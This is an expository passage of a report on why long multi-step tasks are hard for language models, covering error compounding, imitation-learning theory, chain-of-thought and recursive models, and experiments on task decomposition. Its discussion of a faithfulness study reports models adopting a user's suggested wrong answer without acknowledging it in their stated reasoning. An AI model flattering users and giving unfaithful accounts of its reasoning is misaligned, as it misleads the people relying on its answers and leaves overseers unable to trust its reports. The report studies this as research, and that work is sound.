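Real errors may cluster. If a model never errs on half of its tasks and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half, its average accuracy on the first step is 0.99, but its success rate never drops below 50%, however long the tasks get. Step accuracy can also fall during a task, as Sinha and colleagues observed, which makes the horizon shorter than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, partly because coding agents' failures cluster at a particular stage of their work.

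If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and the model then corrects them, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1%, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. Voting among several attempts can have a similar effect. Some mistakes also do no harm, such as misjudging one paragraph about a placebo in the iron review when another paragraph settles the question.

A system that never repairs its mistakes needs higher accuracy per step as tasks get longer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers a system in which any mistake makes the final output wrong. Such a system can't handle tasks of unlimited length at any constant error rate above zero. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, it needs about a tenth of the errors per step.

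### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In some tasks the harm from a mistake keeps growing, so the model needs to recover, and imitation teaches little about recovering. A person who demonstrates good driving stays in lane, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to the lane. An imitator that drifts must act in situations its training rarely covered, and may drift further.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's error rate in the situations that the *expert* visits, and let each step cost at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the chance of making any mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, every remaining step might go wrong, which costs at most $T$. The imitator's total expected cost $J(\pi)$ therefore exceeds the expert's by at most the product of the two:

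$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. In one example it cites, a wrong output causes errors in the predictions that follow it. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes over 100 steps is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if every step started from a correct history.

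The quadratic growth in $T$ applies only to losses that accumulate. If only the success of the whole job counts, a failed job has a loss of 1 whatever happens afterwards, and the chance of failure is still at most $T\varepsilon$, because the imitator makes its first mistake in a familiar situation. Unfamiliar situations make it harder to recover from that mistake, so they do the most harm in tasks where recovery was possible.

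Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The extra cost then grows as $uT\varepsilon$ instead of $T^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations collected during training and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can undo mistakes quickly, but otherwise it may be as large as $T$, in which case DAgger gives no improvement. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

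DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in the situations the learner reaches. For a literature review, a researcher would have to say how to continue unfinished reviews in which the model has already made mistakes, and she may first have to work out what went wrong. Distillation can avoid this human work by having a teacher model supervise the student in the situations the student reaches.

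### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation from recordings can avoid the quadratic penalty without any corrections from the expert. Their conditions are:

- Developers train with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models and penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did.
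- The set of models that training can choose from includes an exact copy of the expert.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

Let $R$ be the largest total payoff that a task can give, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models and $n$ the number of recorded demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitator $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert's expected payoff by at most

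$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The shortfall depends on the length of the task only through $R$, the total reward available. If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with length, so the shortfall grows linearly with the number of steps.

The proof uses the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once during a whole run, instead of the probability that they disagree at a single step. That probability is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the imitator's, because the two paths are identical up to the first disagreement. So a model that rarely departs from complete demonstrations will also rarely go wrong when it acts alone.

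The result is weaker for human experts, because they are not perfectly consistent. When a task either succeeds or fails, its length still doesn't matter, but halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When a task gives a reward at every step, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations must sometimes grow with the square of the task's length, even with DAgger.

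In the first result, $n$ counts *complete* demonstrations. The result shows that 1,000 recordings of week-long reviews could be as useful for learning week-long reviews as 1,000 short recordings are for learning short jobs. It doesn't show that short recordings can replace the long ones, which developers lack.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which the expert and imitator were neural networks with the same architecture, so an exact copy was always possible. The imitator did no worse in longer episodes when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game BeamRider. It did worse on longer sequences when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complicated network for longer sequences.

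It is hard for a language model to imitate people exactly. The model may be too small to represent everything people write, or the writer may know things that aren't in the model's input. For instance, a researcher might leave out a trial because of something she heard at a conference, and nothing in the recording would explain her choice.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that error can again grow with length in this case. Suppose the best available model differs from the expert by $\varepsilon^2$ on a standard measure of distance between whole sequences. Next-token prediction may still choose a model that differs by about $\varepsilon^2T$, up to the maximum of the measure. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has a worst-case penalty at least proportional to length. The data contain enough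 information to avoid this penalty, but the known method for extracting it is impractical. For one simple family of models, an efficient method that removed the penalty almost entirely would break a standard assumption in cryptography.

### Training on short steps and running long chains

The proposals of 2018 relied on demonstrations of single steps, so the results about complete recordings don't apply to them directly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a bound for this case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate on isolated training steps. The total error over a task of $T$ steps is at most

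$$C_T\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C_T$ is a coverage factor. To calculate it, take each situation that comes up in the long task, divide the expected number of times it comes up by its share of the training examples, and keep the largest result. If a situation comes up twice per task on average but makes up only one training example in 10,000, the factor is at least 20,000. If the long task leads to situations that the training set lacks altogether, the bound gives no protection.

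Even a training set that matched the long task perfectly would have a factor of $T$, because the task contains $T$ situations. The total error would be at most $T\varepsilon$, as in the simple formula. The paper also proves that any bound of this kind must depend on length. Good coverage can keep a composed system close to the simple formula, but the middle of a long job is difficult to cover when nobody has recorded such a job.

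Composed answers can also serve as training data, as they do in iterated amplification. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this helps whenever the errors in the parts plus the errors in combining them total less than the model's error on the whole task, because the composed answers are then more accurate than the model's direct ones.

A model's starting accuracy strongly affects its accuracy on longer chains. In a grid-navigation test, a model that began with 79.9% accuracy on one room ended with an average of 19.4% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 99.4% reached 80.9%. A bad rule for combining answers also limits progress. In a task to find the longest run of repeated items in a sequence, a run could cross the boundary between two parts, but the composed labels never contained runs longer than those in the parts, and the model did badly on long runs. More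 rounds of training on such labels would not supply the missing longer runs.

### What written steps make computable

Even if every step in a chain is correct, the chain can still fail if its steps together cannot perform the computation that the task requires.

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all parts of the input in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Running a long program doesn't seem to fit within this limit, because each line may need the result of the previous line, and a model that answers immediately has the same number of layers however long the program is.

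Writing out steps removes this limit. After each token, the model reads everything it has written and runs through all its layers again, so a chain of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 passes. Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and computer scientists usually call these problems efficiently solvable.

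For each such problem, some setting of the network's weights produces a correct chain. The mathematicians choose those weights themselves so that the steps are correct. The theorem therefore shows that a chain of thought can carry out the computation, but not that training on human text will lead to those weights.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even a linear next-token predictor, which is much simpler than a transformer, can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently if its training data spells out suitable intermediate steps. The predictor's power comes largely from those steps, which someone has to supply.

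In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied a model that applies one fixed rule repeatedly. They found that the number of examples needed to learn the rule can be independent of the chain's length. They also constructed a simple family of rules that can express any computation and that a computer can learn in reasonable time from full chains. As in the work of Foster and colleagues, longer chains need not require more examples because every step uses the same rule. For example, a student who knows how to carry digits can add longer numbers without learning anything new. It is much less clear that a long research project uses the same rule throughout.

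### Recursion with small contexts

A chain of thought has to fit into the context window. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses models that can start fresh copies of themselves. When the model writes a *call*, the software pauses it and gives the subtask to a new copy with an empty context. The copy can make calls of its own. When the copy writes a *return*, the software passes its answer back to the caller and discards the rest of the copy's work. This is close to factored cognition, with the same model as every worker.

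Suppose each context is limited to a length proportional to $S$, where $S$ is at least the length of the input. A plain chain of thought can then solve every problem that takes about $S$ steps on a standard theoretical computer, and none that needs much more than $S^2$ steps. The recursive model can solve every problem that takes up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps. A plain chain would need an exponentially longer context to solve the same problems.

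The saving is possible because a subtask can be to find one tiny part of a computation, such as what a certain memory cell contains after a million steps. The answer depends on a few cells one step earlier, which become further subtasks. Each context holds the input, the step number and the cell's position, and a number up to a million takes only about 20 binary digits.

This confirms Ought's belief that a tree of short-sighted workers can in principle carry out any algorithm, though it takes a lot of computation. The calls may have to be nested exponentially deep, and workers in different branches may answer the same question many times. Saving earlier answers would reduce this repetition, but the basic model doesn't save them. Recursion also doesn't help when the input is too long to fit.

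Recursion is much less powerful when calls can be nested only to a fixed depth. The system can then do no more than a single model that periodically summarises its work and deletes the details. With the same context length and nesting depth, more elaborate scaffolds can't solve any problem that the simple call-and-return system can't, unless the tools themselves add power.

This theorem also assumes that every step is correct. Recursion shortens each context by adding steps, so accuracy at each step matters more. By the simple formula, a 50% chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake requires an error rate of at most about one in 1.4 million steps.

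### Whether imitation finds the decomposition

These theorems prove that a decomposition exists for any problem a computer can solve, including Yudkowsky's example of inventing a new optimisation method, if a computer can do that. Yudkowsky doubted that workers who imitate short stretches of human thought would find the decomposition, and the theorems don't settle that. Similarly, the result on longer tasks in *Out of Support* covers carrying out a plan, and doesn't assume that a system which knows every operation in the plan can also discover the plan.

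In their experiments, Yang, Srebro and Li supplied the decomposition. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on the records of a program that solves logic puzzles by fixing one variable at a time and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. The model got 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones right. On hard puzzles, which it had not trained on, it got 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models such as GPT-4o scored close to chance on the hard puzzles, but they were only prompted, not trained on the solver's records, so this comparison is weak evidence about recursion itself.

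In a second, fairer experiment, three small models learned from the same search records for Go on a four-by-four board. One used recursion, one used a plain chain of thought and one could erase and summarise its work. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced 91.8% of the searches exactly, against 73.4% for the chain of thought and 71.0% for the summarising model. On longer searches than any in training, the figures were 38.5%, 1.0% and 5.6% respectively. Models trained by imitation carried out the decomposition better when the format kept subtasks apart, although the recursive model still failed on most of the longer searches.

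In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues examined why separating subtasks helps. They trained two copies of a six-layer transformer on the same calculations, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. One copy read the whole record as a single chain, while the other read only its current subtask.

For new problems of the same kind and length, the two did about equally well once they had enough examples. The theory predicts this, because a chain-of-thought model can ignore everything outside the current subtask, at the cost of a modestly larger network. For longer problems, they came apart. The training records had up to 595 tokens:

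| Length of the test record, compared with the longest in training | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long to equally long | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times as long | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 3 to 5 times as long | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times as long | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Yang, Li and their co-authors suspected that the chain-of-thought model had learned shortcuts, and tested this by planting some. In one set of training problems, an intermediate result always equaled the final answer, so a model with access to it could copy it instead of finishing the calculation. On problems where the two values differed, the chain-of-thought model gave the intermediate result 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the intermediate result, was right 87.3% of the time. Results were similar for five other kinds of shortcut.

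The same paper proves that if the recursive model answers a subtask correctly in training, it will answer that subtask correctly inside any larger problem, since it sees exactly the same text. This guarantee doesn't extend to new subtasks, and the recursive model's accuracy fell in the longest tests, where some subtasks were longer than any in training. A program wrote every call and return in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can work out for itself how to divide a problem. The division is obvious for an arithmetic expression, but finding it may take most of the effort in a research problem.

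### Learning from steps or from final results

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) showed in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final results does not become exponentially harder as jobs grow. The concern arises because outcome training scores a whole job, which seems to give little information about which steps were good. If the difficulty did grow exponentially, developers would have a strong reason to pay for judgements of individual steps.

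In their main setting, developers have recordings of $n$ attempts, each with a total score but no scores for steps. They fit a function that assigns a score to every step, choosing it so that the scores in each attempt add up to roughly the recorded total. They can then use any learning method that requires step scores. For a strategy $\pi$, the error in its estimated total score is at most a constant times

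$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of scoring functions considered and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The coverage factor $C$ compares how often $\pi$ takes each action in each situation with how often the recordings show it. Length enters as a power of $T$, not as an exponential.

For example, take a task with 20 steps, with one possible situation and two possible actions at each step. If the actions in the recorded attempts were chosen at random, each action appears half the time, and $C$ is at most 2. But any complete sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million attempts. The theorem requires good coverage only of individual actions, not of complete sequences.

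This is surprising because the fitted scores could be badly wrong and still give the right totals, with early steps scored too high and later ones too low. Attempts that pass through the same situation prevent this. They reach it by different routes and continue from it in different ways, so errors that cancel in one attempt won't cancel in another.

A language model that keeps its whole chain of thought in view may never be in the same situation twice, because its situation includes every token it has written. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the coverage factor is essentially the one for complete sequences, which can grow exponentially. A scaffold that restarts the model from short notes might come closer to meeting their assumption, if different histories can lead to the same notes.

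The theorem also assumes that the recordings contain the correct steps. If nobody took the right action in some situation, $C$ is infinite, and the total scores can't show that the action was good. Expert iteration has a similar limit.

Developers who can rerun a task from the middle have another way to turn final results into step scores. They finish the task many times from a given point, then many times after taking a particular action there. The action's *advantage* is the second average result minus the first. Jia and colleagues proved that a model trained to maximise exact advantages ends up with the same best strategy as one trained on the real outcome. Scoring each action by the average result after it, without subtracting the first average, can lead to a worse strategy.

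These theorems don't settle whether an overseer's approval is as good as outcome training, because their step scores either add up to the true result or come from observing it. Process-based supervision, as Ought defines it, and MONA's approval signal both deliberately exclude the result. An overseer who misjudges steps therefore trains the model towards a different goal, and more data will not correct that.

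A learner with recorded attempts also doesn't have to find good actions for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for learners that must gather their own experience, learning from final results alone can be exponentially harder than learning from feedback on each step. An agent that almost never finishes a week-long job may be closer to this case than to one where good steps have already been recorded.

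## Early experiments with people and prompted models

In 2018 researchers began testing, first with people, whether workers with little time and little context could work out how to split a task into parts and then complete those parts.

### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called relay programming. A programmer worked for ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle from the website Project Euler, then passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could check. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

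The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The average is a little misleading because the work was unevenly spread. Only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people, and many of the rest were hardly a fair test.

Players lost the most time catching up on earlier work. One recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Debugging was especially hard to hand over. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that was never fixed. Finding it required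 understanding both the puzzle and a large program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

Some players responded by marking which notes others could skip, or by spending a whole turn tidying the document and listing next steps. The organisers thought teams might improve with practice. They hadn't rigorously compared relay teams with people working alone, so they concluded only that inexperienced players in relay were probably less efficient.

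The relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could read the whole puzzle and all the earlier notes. Ought's Mosaic software was stricter and showed each person a single question from a larger tree. By the end of 2018, Ought had run seven one-hour sessions with it, using about 50 hours of participants' time, and described them as exploratory and not as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition (Ought, 2018).

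### Judging arguments one step at a time

In the next experiment, people judged pieces of an argument that somebody else had divided, which was easier than dividing a problem themselves. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against these steps.

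Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated, for example, how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations. The procedure accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 65% for shorter arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim.

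These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data. Two other settings lowered the accuracy of the two-level version to 59% and 55%. The gap between 69% and 65% is only about two arguments, and some judges in the two-level version had more text to read. Ought called the method brittle, mainly because people gave very different answers about the same step.

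Its account of the errors is more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the characters were "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which a judge could reasonably take to mean teenagers. The rest of the review made it fairly clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Rebuttals also had to be quotations, so they could not point out missing evidence. True claims failed for similar reasons, because a reviewer can spend a paragraph making a film sound good without writing any one sentence that would persuade a judge.

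Some of this loss occurred because workers could pass each other only short messages, so longer messages might reduce it. Ought planned to allow written rebuttals and larger trees, and hoped that arguments five levels deep would eventually work for whole collections of books. But results with one level and two were almost the same, so the experiment gave little reason to expect that extra depth would help.

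### Summarising books with GPT-3

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, a task that is easy to divide. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while the novels in its training set averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries into groups, typically of ten to thirteen, and the model summarised each group. These two steps repeated until one summary remained. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to give it some context from the story so far.

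Contractors wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce the kind the contractors preferred. For both tasks, the contractors considered only the text the model had received for that step, rather than the whole book. The researchers estimated that collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

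For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a seven-point scale. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15% scored five. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes in the lowest-level summaries carried through to the final one. Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Information could also be lost without any mistake. If an author builds up resentment between two characters through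 small details, each detail may be too minor for its section's summary, even though the resentment is a main theme of the book.

Training the upper levels was also difficult because their inputs were summaries the model had written, which changed whenever training changed the model. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem of unfamiliar situations for imitators. Training on every level worked no better than training only on the opening sections of books and the first summary that combined them.

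Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation in the largest model, though it also used more data. A fairer test used a smaller model, single sections and equal amounts of data. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did better than one that imitated 20,000 demonstrations, and people took a third as long to provide a comparison as a demonstration. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal.

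Each summary was rewarded separately, so a section summary got no extra reward for leading to a good summary of the book. In this report's terms, that is process-based supervision rather than outcome training. The result fits Christiano's later guess that rewarding approved steps would work better than imitating them.

### Writing out the steps

Other researchers kept the whole problem in one context and had the model write down its intermediate results. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had their model write them in what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. They fine-tuned models of various sizes on sums of up to eight digits. The larger models learned to add with a scratchpad, while models trained to give the answer directly failed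 at every size. On sums of nine or ten digits, the direct models got nothing right, while the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

The scratchpad models had also been trained on more informative data, which could have explained their success. To check, Nye and colleagues took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer without one. They found no significant benefit from the earlier training, so the models' success seems to depend on writing out the steps when answering.

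Scratchpads were less useful when demonstrations were scarce. A model with 137 billion parameters had to predict the output of short Python programs, either directly or by first writing a scratchpad that listed every line executed and the value of each variable. After training on 374 problems, it scored 10.3% directly and 5.1% with the scratchpad. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and ran them to get correct listings. Training on this extra data raised the scratchpad score to 17.3% and lowered the direct score to 5.1%. Adding further listings and millions of single-line examples raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%.

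EleutherAI, an open research group, got GPT-3 to write out steps without any training. Its prompt contained ten solved examples, such as

$$(9\times2+7)\times1-1=(18+7)\times1-1=25\times1-1=25-1=24.$$

GPT-3 solved 66.4% of the simplest expressions this way and 15.4% directly. With three levels of nesting, it solved 17.2% this way and 1.6% directly. Almost half of its attempts at that level were malformed, mostly because of bracket errors.

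EleutherAI also tried a factored version, using some queries to identify the values a function needed and others to combine them. The number of subproblems grew exponentially with depth. Accuracy was 22.0% at the first level, compared with 2.8% for direct answers, but only 0.9% at the third. Errors in the prompt may partly explain the poor results. In the sample prompt EleutherAI published for the combining step, all five worked examples contain a wrong number. One gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44, even though the combining step is supposed to use the values it receives.

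With written steps, GPT-3 scored 22.5% on MathQA, a set of harder multiple-choice word problems where guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the explanations in its examples skipped over conceptual leaps that the model couldn't make. Writing out a solution doesn't help much if one of the steps is nearly as hard as the whole problem.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary language worked as well as formal notation for this purpose. The prompt contained eight solved word problems, each with a few sentences of reasoning. With these examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same examples but no reasoning, it solved 17.9%.

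The gains were largest on problems with several steps. A chain of thought raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7% on one set of multi-step problems, but left it unchanged at 94.1% on a set of single-step problems. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters mostly gained nothing, and their chains of thought were fluent but illogical.

Chains of thought also give a model more computation, which might have explained the gains. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model write a row of dots before its answer, and it did about as badly as when it answered directly. EleutherAI had got the same result by padding its prompts with spaces. Reasoning written *after* the answer didn't help either. These controls suggest that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

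Wei and colleagues read 100 chains of thought from another Google model, LaMDA. Of the 50 that led to right answers, 48 were sound. Of the 50 that led to wrong answers, 23 were almost correct, with one small slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Nothing in the method caught these slips. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this as a general weakness of chains of thought and scratchpads, which record intermediate results but do not check the steps between them.

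### When the model knows both steps

Written steps can help even when a model already knows every fact it needs. In 2022 Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in the GPT-3 family. The models often failed questions that joined two facts about celebrities and other encyclopaedic topics, even though they could recall each fact separately. For example, a model might know who wrote a book and when that person was born, but be unable to give the birth year of the book's author.

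*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) repeated the test on newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and on a wider range of tasks. Some tasks involved facts, such as finding the capital of the country a park is in. Others involved procedures, such as adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. The paper still found the gap, which it defines as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right but their combination wrong.

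Composing short steps should help most in these cases, because the model can already do each step and only has to write down the first result. The gap excludes cases where the model gets one of the steps wrong, which decomposition can't fix. A person has also chosen the two steps in advance.

### Problems longer than the examples

Examples in a prompt are short, so a method for long tasks has to work on problems longer than the examples. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models to join the last letters of the words in a name. All the example names had two words. With a chain of thought, PaLM got 94.8% of three-word names right and 63.0% of four-word names.

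*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used longer lists, of up to 12 words. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits a problem into easier ones. It then solves them in order, with the answers so far included in each new prompt, whereas a chain of thought starts each list from scratch. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", for example, the model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", then adds the last letter of "learning" to get "keg".

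| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

If every word were an independent step, these scores would imply that the error rate per word rose from about 4% on the short lists to 9% on the long ones with chain-of-thought prompting, and from 1.5% to 2.5% with least-to-most prompting. So least-to-most prompting made each step more reliable and reduced the drop in reliability on longer lists. Zhou and colleagues checked that this wasn't just the effect of a longer prompt. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples instead of two raised its score on 12-word lists only to 38.4%.

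The difference was even larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On the longest sequences, chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2% and least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%. However, people had written examples of how to split the commands and chosen other examples to cover every rule of the command language, so the model mainly had to apply those rules.

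On GSM8K, where no fixed rule divides the problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%, although it rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps. Zhou and colleagues then wrote decompositions by hand for the problems the model still got wrong, and with these it could solve nearly all of them. They remarked that splitting a problem into solvable parts is much the same as solving it. Their prompts for dividing mathematics problems also did not work for questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

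The short steps were mostly within the model's ability, but it often failed to find the plan, which had been Yudkowsky's worry in 2018.

People can find decompositions hard to write, too. Wei and colleagues wanted a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried and failed, and a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

*Faith and Fate* (2023) was more pessimistic. It tested transformers on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, and treated each problem as a network of intermediate calculations. Accuracy fell steeply as these networks grew. Models trained on written steps did very well on problems of familiar size but not on larger ones. *Faith and Fate* attributes this to the models matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the general procedure. Such matching resembles the shortcuts that Yang, Li and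 colleagues studied in 2026.

### The price of isolating steps

In 2023 Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared chain of thought with factored decomposition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The paper illustrates the methods with the question of whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

*Direct answering.* The model reads the question and immediately chooses "yes" or "no".

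In a chain of thought, the model writes that Scooby Doo is about the size of a Great Dane and might weigh 150 pounds, that a pouch is about as big as a small pillowcase, and that he therefore would not fit. The original question stays in its context throughout.

In *factored decomposition*, the model first lists subquestions, which copies of it answer in separate contexts. One copy answers what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, and another answers how big a kangaroo's pouch is. Once the first copy answers that he is a Great Dane, the model can ask a third copy how big a Great Dane is. The model then receives the answers, that the dog is at least 32 inches tall at the shoulder and the pouch is about 12 inches deep, and chooses "no". The context given to the copy that described the pouch didn't mention a dog.

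In an intermediate method, the model writes the same subquestions and answers in a single context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested all of these methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with 14 worked examples in each prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | Final answers that change after an added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 79.7% | 63.1% | not applicable |
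| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% |

Isolating the steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, two-thirds of the gain from chain of thought over direct answering. The same format in one context scored 85.6%, so almost all of this loss came from the separate contexts. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that was unanswerable without the original question, then repeated it instead of rephrasing it. On elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored slightly lower than direct answering.

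In return, the written reasoning was more *faithful*, meaning it better described how the model reached its answer. One test added a remark from the user favouring a wrong answer, and the model often went along with it without mentioning it in its reasoning. Factored decomposition lost 9.2 points of accuracy, compared with 21.3 for a chain of thought, because the copies that answered subquestions usually could not tell which answer the user favoured. With the remark added, factored decomposition was the most accurate method as well as the most faithful.

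In the other test, the researchers had a model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on its stated reasoning. By this measure, answers from factored decomposition depended on the stated reasoning far more than answers from a chain of thought did. But a model that notices a mistake and recovers will also keep its answer, so a high score can partly reflect poor error correction, which would be a disadvantage in a long task.

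### Few comparisons with outcome training

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the same model the same problems with and without intermediate steps. This is a good test of whether the steps helped, and they usually did. It can't show whether a model trained on final results would have done better, because the researchers seldom included one.

Wei and colleagues provide the closest comparison. The best earlier score on GSM8K was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on solutions and combined with a verifier, a second network trained to recognise correct ones. That system used outcome information to choose among its attempts. PaLM beat it narrowly with only eight examples in its prompt, but PaLM was a much larger model. With the same prompting method, the largest GPT-3 model scored 46.9% and Codex, a related model trained on code, scored 63.1%. The choice of model affected the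 score more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning with a verifier.

The Anthropic experiment doesn't show what imitation could do alone, because its model had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a network trained on human preferences picked the best of five samples. Both were true for every method, so the comparison between methods is fair.

In 2021, Nye and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a model would learn for itself how to use a scratchpad. It would be rewarded for correct answers, with a smaller reward when it used more tokens. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on a similar principle.

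## Experiments on executing a given plan for thousands of steps

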